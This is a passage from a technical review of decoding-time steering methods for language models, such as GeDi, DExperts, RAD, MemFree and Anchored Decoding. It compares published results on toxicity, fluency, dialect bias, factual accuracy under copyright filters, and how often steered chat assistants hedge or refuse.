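over the k most likely tokens, where ρ is the score and β the strength. This is the exponential reweighting that the theory describes, applied one token at a time. At a β of 50, a score advantage of 0.1 makes a token about 148 times as likely relative to its rival.

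Suppose a match report begins "The referee was an", and the model is choosing between "idiot", "amateur" and "expert". For GeDi and RAD, let the safety scores of these words be 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, in that order. For DExperts, let the ratios P⁺/P⁻ be 0.2, 0.8 and 1.25.

| Next word | Unsteered | GeDi, W = 30 | DExperts, α = 2 | RAD, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 50% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| amateur | 30% | 7.9% | 36.6% | 1.6% |
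| expert | 20% | 92.1% | 59.6% | 98.4% |

All three methods suppress the insult. They also reverse the ranking of the other two words, although "amateur" is harmless and may well be true. The scores are invented, so the table does not show which method has the smallest side effects.

### Toxicity and perplexity on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on GPT-2 Large. They took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. The toxic rate in the table is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. Deng and Raffel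 later published a similar table that added their own method.

| Method | Toxic rate, Liu and colleagues | Perplexity, Liu and colleagues | Toxic rate, Deng and Raffel | Perplexity, Deng and Raffel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | – | – |
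| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | – | – | 2.6% | 12.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | – | – | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 30 | – | – | 2.2% | 17.3 |

The two papers give identical perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, but their unsteered baselines are far apart. DExperts raises perplexity by 27% against a baseline of 25.5 but nearly triples it against 11.3. Deng and Raffel state that they took most of their baseline results from two earlier papers, one of them by Liu and colleagues, so the rows may not have been measured under the same conditions. It is safer to compare the three older methods with the 25.5 baseline, because the same team measured it alongside them. Copying results between papers can also introduce wrong numbers. For steering towards positive sentiment, Liu and colleagues give DExperts a perplexity of 45.83, while the later table has 25.83.

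Toxic rates also changed between the papers. Perspective API receives regular updates, so Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods in 2023, and the unsteered rate was about half its earlier value. Toxic rates from different years are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and method.

DExperts had the best result in the first pair of columns, cutting the unsteered model's toxic rate by 75% with a modest rise in perplexity. GeDi cut the rate by 58% and more than doubled perplexity. DExperts without its expert performed much like GeDi, cutting the rate by 63% and doubling perplexity. It also repeated itself more across its 25 continuations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weaker contrast between the two models being compared. An expert trained on the same kind of comments as the anti-expert helps cancel out differences unrelated to toxicity, such as the casual style of online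 comments.

PPLM appears to have raised perplexity for almost no benefit, but that may be specific to this run. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an earlier measurement in which PPLM cut GPT-2's toxic rate on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 17%. In the paper's own trial on a different model, PPLM cut the rate from 44% to 25%.

The RAD rows look much better than the rest. At a β of 30 and a k of 20, RAD has a toxic rate close to that of DExperts and a perplexity of only 12.7. Some of that advantage comes from sampling among just 20 words, which makes text more predictable with or without steering. Widening the choice to 50 words at the same β raised perplexity by 4.6 points, while raising β from 10 to 100 at a k of 20 added only 1.2. The table lacks an unsteered model with the same top-k setting, which a fair test would need.

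RAD's results show how fluency worsens as steering gets stronger. Raising β from 10 to 100 cut the toxic rate from 7.6% to 0.5% and raised perplexity from 12.5 to 13.7. Raising it from 100 to 300 cut the toxic rate by only another 0.4 points but raised perplexity to 20.0, so removing the last few toxic continuations hurt fluency much more than removing most of the others. Liu and colleagues found a similar flattening when they steered sentiment, and chose a strength at about the point where further losses in fluency brought little extra control.

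Average perplexity can also hide rare failures. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards positive text, average perplexity rose from 29 to 142. They attribute the rise to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that the model's output was sometimes completely incoherent. A model that garbles one answer in fifty can have the same average as one whose answers are all slightly awkward, but users would experience the two differently.

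Perplexity is an even weaker measure of meaning. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues used positive and negative experts to steer a model that rewrites sentences. When steered towards negativity, the model rewrote a sentence calling oat milk tasty and good for the environment as "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." When steered towards positivity, it reduced a complaint about horrible staff at a restaurant with great food to "A very nice restaurant". These are a few selected outputs from a preliminary system, but they show that steering for tone can reverse or delete a claim and still produce fluent text.

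### The cost for minority language

Averages over web prompts can hide large differences between groups of users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM, GeDi and best-of-10 reranking to GPT-2 Medium, and also tested a version of the model further trained on non-toxic text.

While Liu and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable the steered model's output was to another model, Xu and colleagues used it to measure how well the steered model itself predicted tweets that people had written. A rise in Xu and colleagues' figures means that steering has made ordinary human language less probable under the model, so the model is worse at understanding it and less likely to produce it.

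The researchers used three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first was in white-aligned English, the variety researchers associate with white American users. The second contained equivalents of the same tweets in African-American English, and the third had 1,000 tweets that mentioned identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with identity words. GeDi produced nearly infinite perplexity at its default strength of 30, so the researchers reduced the strength to 0.3 for the main comparison. Unsteered GPT-2 already had about three times as high a perplexity on African-American English as on white-aligned English. When the researchers varied the steering strength, this ratio reached almost 400 at the strongest setting.

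Xu and colleagues trace the difference to the classifiers' training data. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments are also directed at minorities, so identity words appear more often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels gives low safety scores to harmless sentences, and steering by those scores moves the model away from both the dialect and discussion of minorities. Stronger steering makes the problem worse because it amplifies the classifier's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

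The researchers also collected human ratings. They used the first half of each of 100 tweets as a prompt, 50 in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English, and generated 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each steered continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less on topic, and workers rated all three steering methods as less fluent than the unsteered model. Quality was lower on every measure for prompts in African-American English, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation for its relevance only half as often as on white-aligned prompts. After one such prompt, about confronting a man who had been disrespectful to a woman, GeDi continued "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

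Reranking does not change the model's own probabilities, so GPT-2's perplexity on the tweets stays the same. Workers still found the selected continuations less fluent, probably because the classifier picked the least toxic of ten candidates regardless of how well it was written. Reranking also suppressed toxicity poorly when the prompt was toxic, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a non-toxic continuation to select.

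Part of the rise in perplexity may come from a mismatch in the data. The classifiers were trained on online news comments and the test used tweets, so some increase would be expected even without any bias. But the mismatch applies to all the tweets, so it explains the increase on white-aligned tweets better than the much larger increase on the others.

### What human raters noticed

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reached a milder conclusion about quality. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. Their version of reranking generated up to four continuations and stopped as soon as one received a toxicity score below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. On non-toxic prompts, this reduced the toxic rate from 44% to 5%, or to 3% when combined with PPLM.

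Annotators rated 300 samples for each setting, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether each continuation was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with its prompt. Ratings differed from those of the unsteered model by at most 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency.

These small differences are compatible with the large majorities in the other experiment. If steering makes every continuation slightly worse, most people who see two versions side by side will prefer the unsteered one, but raters using a three-point scale may give both the same score. The experiments also differed in that Welbl and colleagues did not test GeDi, which had the worst relevance ratings, and used web text as prompts instead of halves of tweets. A reasonable reading is that PPLM and reranking make continuations of ordinary web text only slightly worse, and that a direct comparison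 can still detect the difference.

Compared with human ratings, the toxicity scores also became less reliable as suppression grew stronger. Annotators considered most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 after strong suppression to be harmless. Pushing those scores down further would therefore mostly suppress harmless text. Mentions of minority identities were especially common among the false alarms, consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues.

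Welbl and colleagues add a proof that explains why reranking and similar filters can look almost free. They consider the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's texts, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

If a filter accepts at least one in four texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, equivalent to a 1.4% rise in perplexity. The limit holds however biased the filter is. A classifier that flagged every text about actresses would stay within it if it accepted enough other texts, so a small change in perplexity doesn't show that filtering has preserved a topic.

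In the same study, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The drop came from filtering the data before training the model, which left only 22% of the documents. It does not show that steering a finished model would reduce accuracy by as much.

*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) makes the strongest case against relying on perplexity. Its method adds a small trained block to a frozen copy of GPT-2. The block produces one set of logits for the label "toxic" and another for "non-toxic". The program then lowers any token that scores higher under the toxic label, in proportion to the gap. The method resembles DExperts with both extra models combined into one, except that it never boosts a token.

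On toxic prompts, the method produced text with a perplexity of 160, compared with 59 for unsteered GPT-2, 96 for DExperts and 201 for GeDi. Although its perplexity was higher than that of DExperts, 45 participants rated its text more grammatical and more fluent than text from DExperts or GeDi, and equally coherent. One reason for this mismatch is that the most likely continuation of an insulting prompt is another insult, so a polite continuation has a higher perplexity even when it is well written.

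This supports the claim that text with high perplexity can still be rated well, but it doesn't show that steering was harmless, because participants compared three steered systems with each other and not with unsteered GPT-2. Kwak and colleagues also attribute most of the added perplexity to incoherent text that the model produced while avoiding toxic continuations, and they describe some loss of fluency on toxic prompts as unavoidable. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they compared DExperts with the unsteered model. On 120 non-toxic prompts, raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2 despite the 27% rise in perplexity. However, those continuations were at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for a text to become incoherent.

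### Larger and newer models

Deng and Raffel repeated their experiment on LLaMA, a family of Meta models from 2023, with k set to 20. The table gives results for the smallest and largest versions.

| Model | Setting | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Unsteered | 21.2% | 12.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | β = 100 | 7.2% | 15.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | β = 500 | 1.6% | 30.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | Unsteered | 21.5% | 10.4 |
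| LLaMA 65B | β = 100 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | β = 500 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

A ninefold increase in size barely changed the trade-off between the two LLaMA models. At a β of 100, both lost about two thirds of their toxic rate, and their perplexity rose by 17% or 18%. When steering removed over 90% of the toxic rate, perplexity more than doubled in both, and the text had fewer distinct word pairs for its length. Steering had worked better on the older GPT-2 Large, where a β of 100 removed 98% of the toxic rate and raised perplexity by about 21% from a baseline of 11.3. Deng and Raffel suggest that the scorer was a poor match for LLaMA, because it divides text into tokens differently and may give distorted scores. They recommend using a small model from the same family as the main one. RAD's extra computation did shrink relative to the usual amount as models grew, from 3.4 times the usual total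 on GPT-2 Large to only 3% more than usual on the 65-billion-parameter model.

Some later methods include a fluency check. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that temporarily adjusts a small set of parameters in the upper half of the model's layers as the model writes. If the finished text has too high a perplexity, the program discards it and tries again with fewer layers adjusted. If no attempt passes, it returns the most fluent one. Yang and colleagues report minimal loss of quality. They also found that DExperts reduced toxicity more than the other methods they compared but increased social bias, meaning differences in how the model writes about demographic groups. A perplexity check should catch a collapse like those of PPLM, but it would miss the change from "amateur"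 to "expert" in the match report because both sentences are fluent.

In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested four models released between 2019 and 2023: GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B. They compared the anti-expert version of DExperts with several other methods, including one that shifts the numerical representation of each word away from toxic text. They report that the strength that best balances suppression and language quality differs for each model, so a developer has to tune these methods again for every new one. They also note that text sampled purely from the difference between a normal and a toxic model often lacks coherence and grammar. To guard against this, they drop any token to which the normal model assigns a much lower probability than its most likely token, a method similar to min-p sampling.

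Their solution is to retrain models instead of steering them. They use the difference between GPT-2 XL and a toxic copy of it to generate a small collection of text, then train the other models on that text, using the same settings for each. They report less toxicity than earlier methods, with little loss of language quality. Steering has to be tuned separately for each model, which limits how far the older results apply to other models. For example, the 27% rise in perplexity that DExperts caused on GPT-2 Large at a strength of 2 is a poor guide to the effect of the same strength on Llama 2, and a worse guide to its effect on a current assistant.

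## Experiments that check facts after text is suppressed

Copyright experiments can show whether steering makes a model write falsehoods, because the original article supplies the correct answers. In toxicity experiments, most of the continuations are invented, so there is no true version to compare them with. A publisher may object when a model reproduces a news article, but under US law nobody owns the facts in it. Wei and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president. A filter should stop the model from copying the article but still let it state that fact. Since only the wording is flagged, any fact the model loses is an unwanted side effect of steering.

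### Two ways to suppress a passage

MemFree, the blocklist filter that replaces a blocked token with the next-ranked one, stores the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) of the listed texts in a Bloom filter. This compact index never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. If n is 6, the model can copy five tokens in a row from a listed text but not six.

Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, is the variant of anti-expert decoding that uses the flagged passage in place of a second model. It first searches the blocklist for a passage that resembles the user's request. If it finds a close enough match, it steers by this formula:

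steered logits = (1 + α) · z − α · z′

Here z is the normal logits, z′ is the logits with the passage in the context, and α is the strength. Tokens that the passage makes more likely get lower scores.

R-CAD lowers a token's logit in proportion to how much the passage raises it, even when the token states a fact. Suppose a listed article reports that a trial starts on Tuesday, and a user asks for the day. The model's normal logits are 5 for "Tuesday" and 4 for "Monday", so "Tuesday" has a probability of 73%. With the article in view, the logit of "Tuesday" rises to 8 and "Monday" stays at 4. At an α of 1, the steered logits are 2 and 4, and the probability of "Tuesday" falls to 12%. At an α of 3, they are −4 and 4, and the model almost always answers "Monday".

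### Questions about listed news articles

Wei and colleagues built a test called CoTaEval to measure this damage. They took CNN articles that come with questions and answers and put some of them on a blocklist. They then asked 500 questions about the blocklisted articles and 500 about others. In one condition, the model had the article in its input, as it would after a web search. In the other, they first trained Llama 2 7B further on the articles so that it memorised them.

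They scored answers with word-level F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. They summarised suppression as a win rate, the chance that a method copies less than a randomly chosen rival on a random example and similarity measure. The table shows the results when the input included the article.

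| Model | Setting | Win rate | F1, listed articles | F1, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unsteered | 25.4% | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Unsteered | 15.9% | 59.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | MemFree | 62.8% | 51.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unsteered | 16.4% | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MemFree | 71.8% | 55.9 | 61.8 |

MemFree lowered each model's F1 on the listed articles by 11% to 14%, more than the margins of error of about 3 points can explain. The losses on other articles were within those margins. The largest model lost at least as much as the smaller ones.

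The loss did not appear in MMLU scores, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the filter had not reduced accuracy. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2 with and without MemFree, and the 70B version scored 61.9 both times. MMLU's questions aren't about the listed articles, and a multiple-choice answer is usually a single letter, so a filter that looks for copied runs of text has almost nothing to block. Scores for book summaries also changed too little to measure, but they were based on overlap with a reference summary, and even unsteered models scored only about 15 to 27 out of 100.

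The experiments used chat models from 2023 and 2024. Win rates depend on which methods are compared, so they are not suppression rates. MemFree on Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 45.7% in the main comparison and 63.0% in a later one, with identical accuracy in both. F1 counts a misspelled word as wrong, so a drop of 6.6 points does not mean that 6.6% of answers became false.

On the model that had memorised the articles, F1 on the listed articles was 40.5 both without steering and with R-CAD, because a short question without context doesn't resemble a news article closely enough to trigger R-CAD. Forcing the search to return the right article for every question lowered F1 to 14.9 at an α of 1, 8.3 at 2 and 5.7 at 3. The loss of accuracy in use therefore depends almost entirely on how often questions, rather than attempts to copy, trigger R-CAD. A user who quotes a paragraph and asks about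 it would be more likely to trigger it than one who asks a short question. R-CAD also roughly halved the speed of generation.

CoTaEval also includes top-k perturbation, which adds random noise to the scores of the leading tokens. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered F1 on the listed articles from 53.9 to 19.1 and MMLU from 48.2 to 35.4. These drops should not count as evidence about steering away from flagged content, because the noise affects every text, flagged or not. Comparing the method with MemFree does help show how much targeting matters. On Gemma 2 9B, random noise and MemFree had nearly the same win rate (70.8% and 71.8%), but F1 was 13.3 with noise and 55.9 with MemFree.

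### How a filter makes a true number false

One of the listed articles, about a tropical storm near Belize, contains the words "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season begins Sunday". Unsteered Llama 2 7B copied this correctly, but with MemFree it wrote "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the filter could allow "2", "0" and "0" and then reject the "8" that would have completed a listed run of tokens. The next acceptable token ended the number early.

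The same output contains errors that are harder to notice than the obviously wrong "200". The article forecasts up to 10 inches of rain over Belize and up to 15 in isolated areas, while the filtered version gives 15 for both. The filtered version also lowers the predicted number of named storms from 16 to 15, which a reader would have no reason to question, and changes hurricanes of "Category 3 or above" to Category 2. The unsteered model got all of these right.

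In this example, the filter made the facts less reliable but left most of the article's wording in place. The near-copied text passed the filter because it contained small errors, such as "issueda", "huricanes" and missing spaces, which break an exact match but leave the words recognizable.

Blocking listed text can also introduce errors into unrelated answers. Wei and colleagues give an example from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by another language model. A user asks how much a company invested over two years if it spent $8,000 in the first and half of that in the second. The unsteered model answers $12,000. With a blocklist of news articles, the model works through the same steps correctly but then writes "$12,00". The filter probably matched a run of digits and zeros from some article. The grader lowered the score only from 10 to 9, so a wrong final answer can have little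 effect on the average score on such a test.

Numbers, dates and names are especially vulnerable to this kind of filter. A writer can usually rephrase an opinion or a description, but a date has few correct forms, and the next-ranked token is often another digit. This is the substitution we would expect from the Nobel example, except that here the model was copying from an article in its input that contained the correct answer.

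### Why the first MemFree study found no loss

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), who introduced MemFree, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They applied MemFree to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, and reported no observable effect on usefulness. Their blocklist contained runs of 10 tokens that occurred at least 10 times in the model's training data.

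The length of the run explains most of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues repeated their test on Llama 2 7B with longer runs:

| Length of blocked run | Win rate | F1, listed articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.2% | 53.9 |
| 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 |
| 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 |
| 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 |

When MemFree blocks runs of 12 tokens, the loss is 0.4 points, far below the margin of error. A run that long is usually a whole clause, which the model can reword while keeping the fact, whereas a run of six may be little more than a name and a date. Blocking only longer runs also suppresses less text, so the versions of MemFree that preserve facts also allow more copying.

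The two teams also measured different things. Ippolito and colleagues measured the share of reference answers in 18 standard tests that a model could not reproduce exactly because they contain a blocked run. The share was only 1.1% for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but fewer than 10% of those answers have 10 or more tokens, so most were too short to contain a blocked run. Among the runs in the longer answers, 5.9% were blocked, and the figure was about 10% for two other question sets. Several of their examples are names, such as Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando, a Spanish art academy.

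The share was much higher for formal writing. About 89% of reference summaries of US bills and 87% of those of scientific papers contained at least one blocked run, often the title of a law or a stock phrase. A stock phrase can be reworded without making the summary wrong, but changing a law's title introduces a factual error. Ippolito and colleagues warn that blocking shorter runs would lower benchmark scores, and that even 10 tokens may be too strict for tasks based on facts. Their result supports the claim that MemFree rarely interferes with ordinary text when it blocks only long runs, but it doesn't show whether the model still answers correctly when the filter interferes.

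### Mixing a risky model with a safe one

A newer approach replaces the blocklist with a second model. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, start from a "risky" model, which may have memorised copyrighted text, and a "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the program looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model stays within a budget. The solution has a simple form:

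steered probability ∝ (safe probability)ʷ × (risky probability)¹⁻ʷ

The program sets the weight w, between 0 and 1, as low as the budget allows.

Suppose the risky model has memorised a novel and gives the next word, "dusk", a probability of 95% and "night" 5%, while the safe model gives "dusk" 5% and "night" 95%. The divergence of the risky model from the safe one is 2.65 nats. A budget of at least 2.65 nats leaves the risky model's probabilities unchanged. With a budget of 0.83 nats, w is one half and each word gets 50%. With a budget of zero, the output follows the safe model's probabilities.

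The user sets an average budget per token, k. Where the two models agree, the program uses little of the budget and carries the rest forward to later tokens. It also deducts from the budget at the start if the prompt looks memorised, meaning that the risky model assigns some of the prompt's words a much higher probability than the safe model does. The restriction is therefore tightest in the first few words, where most copying begins. Once the output departs from the memorised text, the risky model is less likely to return to it.

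The formal guarantee limits total divergence over the whole text, but it is loose at the settings that preserve the most quality. At k = 5, a 200-token text has a budget of 1,000 nats, which rules out very little. The evidence of protection at that setting comes mainly from the researchers' measurements of copying.

For their main comparison, He and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and their own 1.8-billion-parameter model as the safe one. They measured copying with six overlap metrics on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. A method's suppression score is the share of the gap between the risky and safe models that it closes, averaged over the six metrics. This score is better than a win rate because it doesn't depend on which other methods are tested.

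The accuracy test used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and web search results to check each claim in biographies of 183 people. Factual precision is the share of claims that were supported. The same model graded the fluency of the continuations of the novels from 1 to 5.

The comparison covers MemFree and R-CAD along with two methods that also use a second model. At each step, CP-Fuse chooses the distribution that minimises the larger of its accumulated divergences from the two models. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of about a hundred common words, such as "the", "was" and "before", from a small model and those of all other words from the large one. Changing these common words is meant to break up a memorised passage while leaving names and numbers unchanged.

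He and colleagues highlight the best result of each method that closes at least 75% of the gap. The table orders those results by the share of the gap they close and adds other settings of Anchored Decoding so that each method has a close match. The shares come from averaging the six measures in their full results.

| Method | Copying gap closed | Factual precision | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |
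| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| R-CAD, α = 1 | 86% | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 4 | 87% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| MemFree, runs of 3 | 90% | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| TokenSwap | 93% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 3 | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| CP-Fuse | 97% | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 2 | 98% | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| Safe model alone | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |

Without steering, factual precision is 0.52. MemFree and R-CAD lose 29% of that, TokenSwap 15% and CP-Fuse 62%. Anchored Decoding has no measurable loss until it has closed almost the whole gap. Its advantage holds at matched levels of suppression, so a gentler setting doesn't explain it. He and colleagues found the same top-ranked methods in the same order with five other pairs of models, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout as the risky models.

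The losses of the other methods partly reflect how He and colleagues used them. MemFree passed the 75% cutoff only with runs of three tokens, short enough to block "born in Seoul". With runs of 10, it kept a factual precision of 0.51 but closed only 37% of the gap, so the trade-off from CoTaEval reappears on a newer and larger model. For the biographies, the researchers also filled the blocklists of MemFree and R-CAD with Wikipedia passages retrieved about their subjects, so the facts themselves could be suppressed. R-CAD at an α of 0.75 narrowly missed the cutoff, closing 73% of the gap with a precision of 0.46 and a fluency of 3.73, so its headline result would look better with a slightly lower cutoff.

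The test suited CP-Fuse even less. The method is meant for two equally capable models trained on separate sets of copyrighted text. Here it had to stay about as close to a small model that gets 9% of its claims right as to one that gets 52% right. The resulting precision of 0.20 fairly represents CP-Fuse with this pair of models, but not in its intended setting.

TokenSwap's loss is more surprising because it never directly alters a name or a number. Its word list includes "before", "after", "without", "was" and "will", so the small model may determine whether someone is described as moving to Paris before or after a war. Each of these words also changes the text that the large model continues from.

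### What a safe model doesn't know

Anchored Decoding can still produce false facts when the budget, k, is small. In He and colleagues' example biographies of IU, a South Korean singer and actress, the text at a k of 1 correctly states that she was born in Seoul. At 0.5, it keeps her date of birth but gives her birthplace as Los Angeles. At 0.1, it describes her as an American singer with a hit single called "I'm Not a Girl". In another example, with a different safe model, the novelist Alma Katsu is described as a salsa dancer who founded a club in New York.

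The method cannot distinguish a memorised sentence from a memorised fact. If the two words in the earlier example are "Seoul" and "Los Angeles" instead of "dusk" and "night", the arithmetic is identical, and a small budget moves the answer towards that of the model that lacks the fact. Most facts survive at larger budgets because the two models' predictions usually differ less in biographies than in copied passages. He and colleagues measured this on 180 prompts of each kind and found the largest differences in the copyrighted text.

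The researchers sorted the biographies by how often each person appears in text. Precision for famous people recovered quickly as the budget grew, but precision for obscure people rose more slowly and levelled off lower, partly because the risky model was itself unreliable about them. An average over all 183 biographies therefore understates the loss of precision on questions about obscure people, where a large model is most useful.

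General benchmarks also do not show this loss of accuracy. At a k of 1.5, Anchored Decoding scored 30.3% on one version of TruthfulQA, compared with 30.0% for the unsteered model, but its factual precision on biographies fell from 0.52 to 0.48. At a k of 1, precision was 0.43. When writing a biography, the model must produce each fact word by word, with the safe model influencing every word, whereas a test with fixed answer choices requires it only to recognise the fact.

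Factual precision counts only the claims that a text makes, so a vague biography with a few safe statements can outscore a detailed one. The baseline was also low, with nearly half of the unsteered model's claims lacking support. That model was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. An assistant might start with higher precision and lose a different amount. The results are strong evidence that the choice of method matters when methods suppress flagged content equally, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in a current product.

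### Invented answers and admissions of ignorance

A wrong birthplace does more harm than an answer such as "I don't know where she was born". Base models rarely give the second kind of answer, so the biography test can't show which kind a steered assistant would give. Research on unlearning, where the aim is to remove chosen knowledge from a model, addresses this question more directly.

Most unlearning methods retrain the model, but *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) suppresses knowledge by shifting the model's activations while it answers. In some of the paper's examples, the model confidently invents facts. In one, it gives the right number of biographical details about a person's parents and the right kind of influence, but assigns them to the wrong parent. On yes-or-no questions, it sometimes supports its answer with a false justification. Other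 answers are evasive, acknowledging the person but giving no facts. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each problem occurs.

The paper's explanation resembles the account of token bans. A model stores a fact as a link between a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "mother's profession" and "nurse". Steering away from the object leaves the subject and relation in place, so the model still completes the sentence with a profession, but a different one. The paper also notes that a model can give a wrong answer under greedy decoding while the true answer keeps a fair share of the probability, as with the milder bias in the Nobel example.

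Retrained models have similar problems. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods and found that none met their standard of honesty, which requires a model to admit consistently that it no longer knows something. One example concerns Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. The model invented a description of the drug after one method scrambled its internal representation of such knowledge, and it produced strings of repeated tokens after another method lowered the probability of the original answers. Models retrained with either type of method seldom admitted ignorance, even when the prompt strongly reminded them that they could.

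Some apparent admissions of ignorance were also false. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an extra option to multiple-choice questions, several badly damaged models chose it often. The rate fell towards chance when the researchers moved the option to random positions, because the models had been choosing a position on the list. Methods that train a model to refuse had the opposite fault. The model declined to answer but still picked the right option in a multiple-choice test, so it had kept the knowledge.

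Retraining changes a model far more than a filter does, so these results don't show how often a model would invent facts under MemFree or Anchored Decoding. They do suggest that removing the right answer doesn't by itself make a model admit it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues needed a separate round of training for that, which aligned the model's activations on forgotten topics with those of a refusal. They then asked each question a second time, and the resulting model refused in both rounds nearly twice as often as the next best method.

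## Experiments on chat assistants: helpfulness, hedging and refusal

Unlike base models, chat assistants are trained to decline some requests, so when steering blocks the answer an assistant would have given, a refusal or a cautious, evasive answer is often among the most likely alternatives. Steering can therefore make an assistant less useful without making it state anything false. Most experiments measure this loss by having another language model judge whether each answer is harmful and whether it does what the user asked.

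### Four ways to choose the next token

Einbinder and colleagues compared their value filter with three older methods: ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS. In their trial, all four used the same classifier's estimate of V, the chance that the answer will end up safe. The methods differ in how they use it:

- ARGS adds w × V to the probability of each of the 40 leading tokens and always picks the highest total.
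- Controlled decoding draws 40 tokens from the model, reweights them by exp(λV), and draws one of them at random.
- CARDS draws one token and accepts it with probability min(1, exp((V − τ)/0.1)). A token always passes if its V reaches the threshold τ, and passes less often the further it falls short. After a rejection, the program tries other tokens. The threshold moves towards a target as the answer grows.
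- The value filter draws one token and accepts it if V is at least c. Otherwise it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest V if none does.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the answer so far reads "The quickest way is to".

| Next word | V | Unsteered | ARGS, w = 2 | Controlled decoding, λ = 10 | CARDS, τ = 0.95 | Value filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
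| spray | 0.80 | 60% | 0% | 21% | 25% | 60% |
| call | 0.97 | 30% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 30% |
| wait | 0.99 | 10% | 0% | 23% | 19% | 10% |

The three older methods steer away from "spray" because the other words score slightly higher, even though "spray" leads to a safe answer 80% of the time. The value filter ignores score differences between words above its threshold. The scores are invented, and the table shows the older methods at the strongest settings in the trial, so it exaggerates a typical step. ARGS would still pick "spray" with w at 1, and a value filter with c at 0.9 would ban it.

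### What value filtering costs

Einbinder and colleagues steered three small assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many requests for harmful help. Each point on their main curves is an average over 500 prompts, but they don't name the model in the captions.

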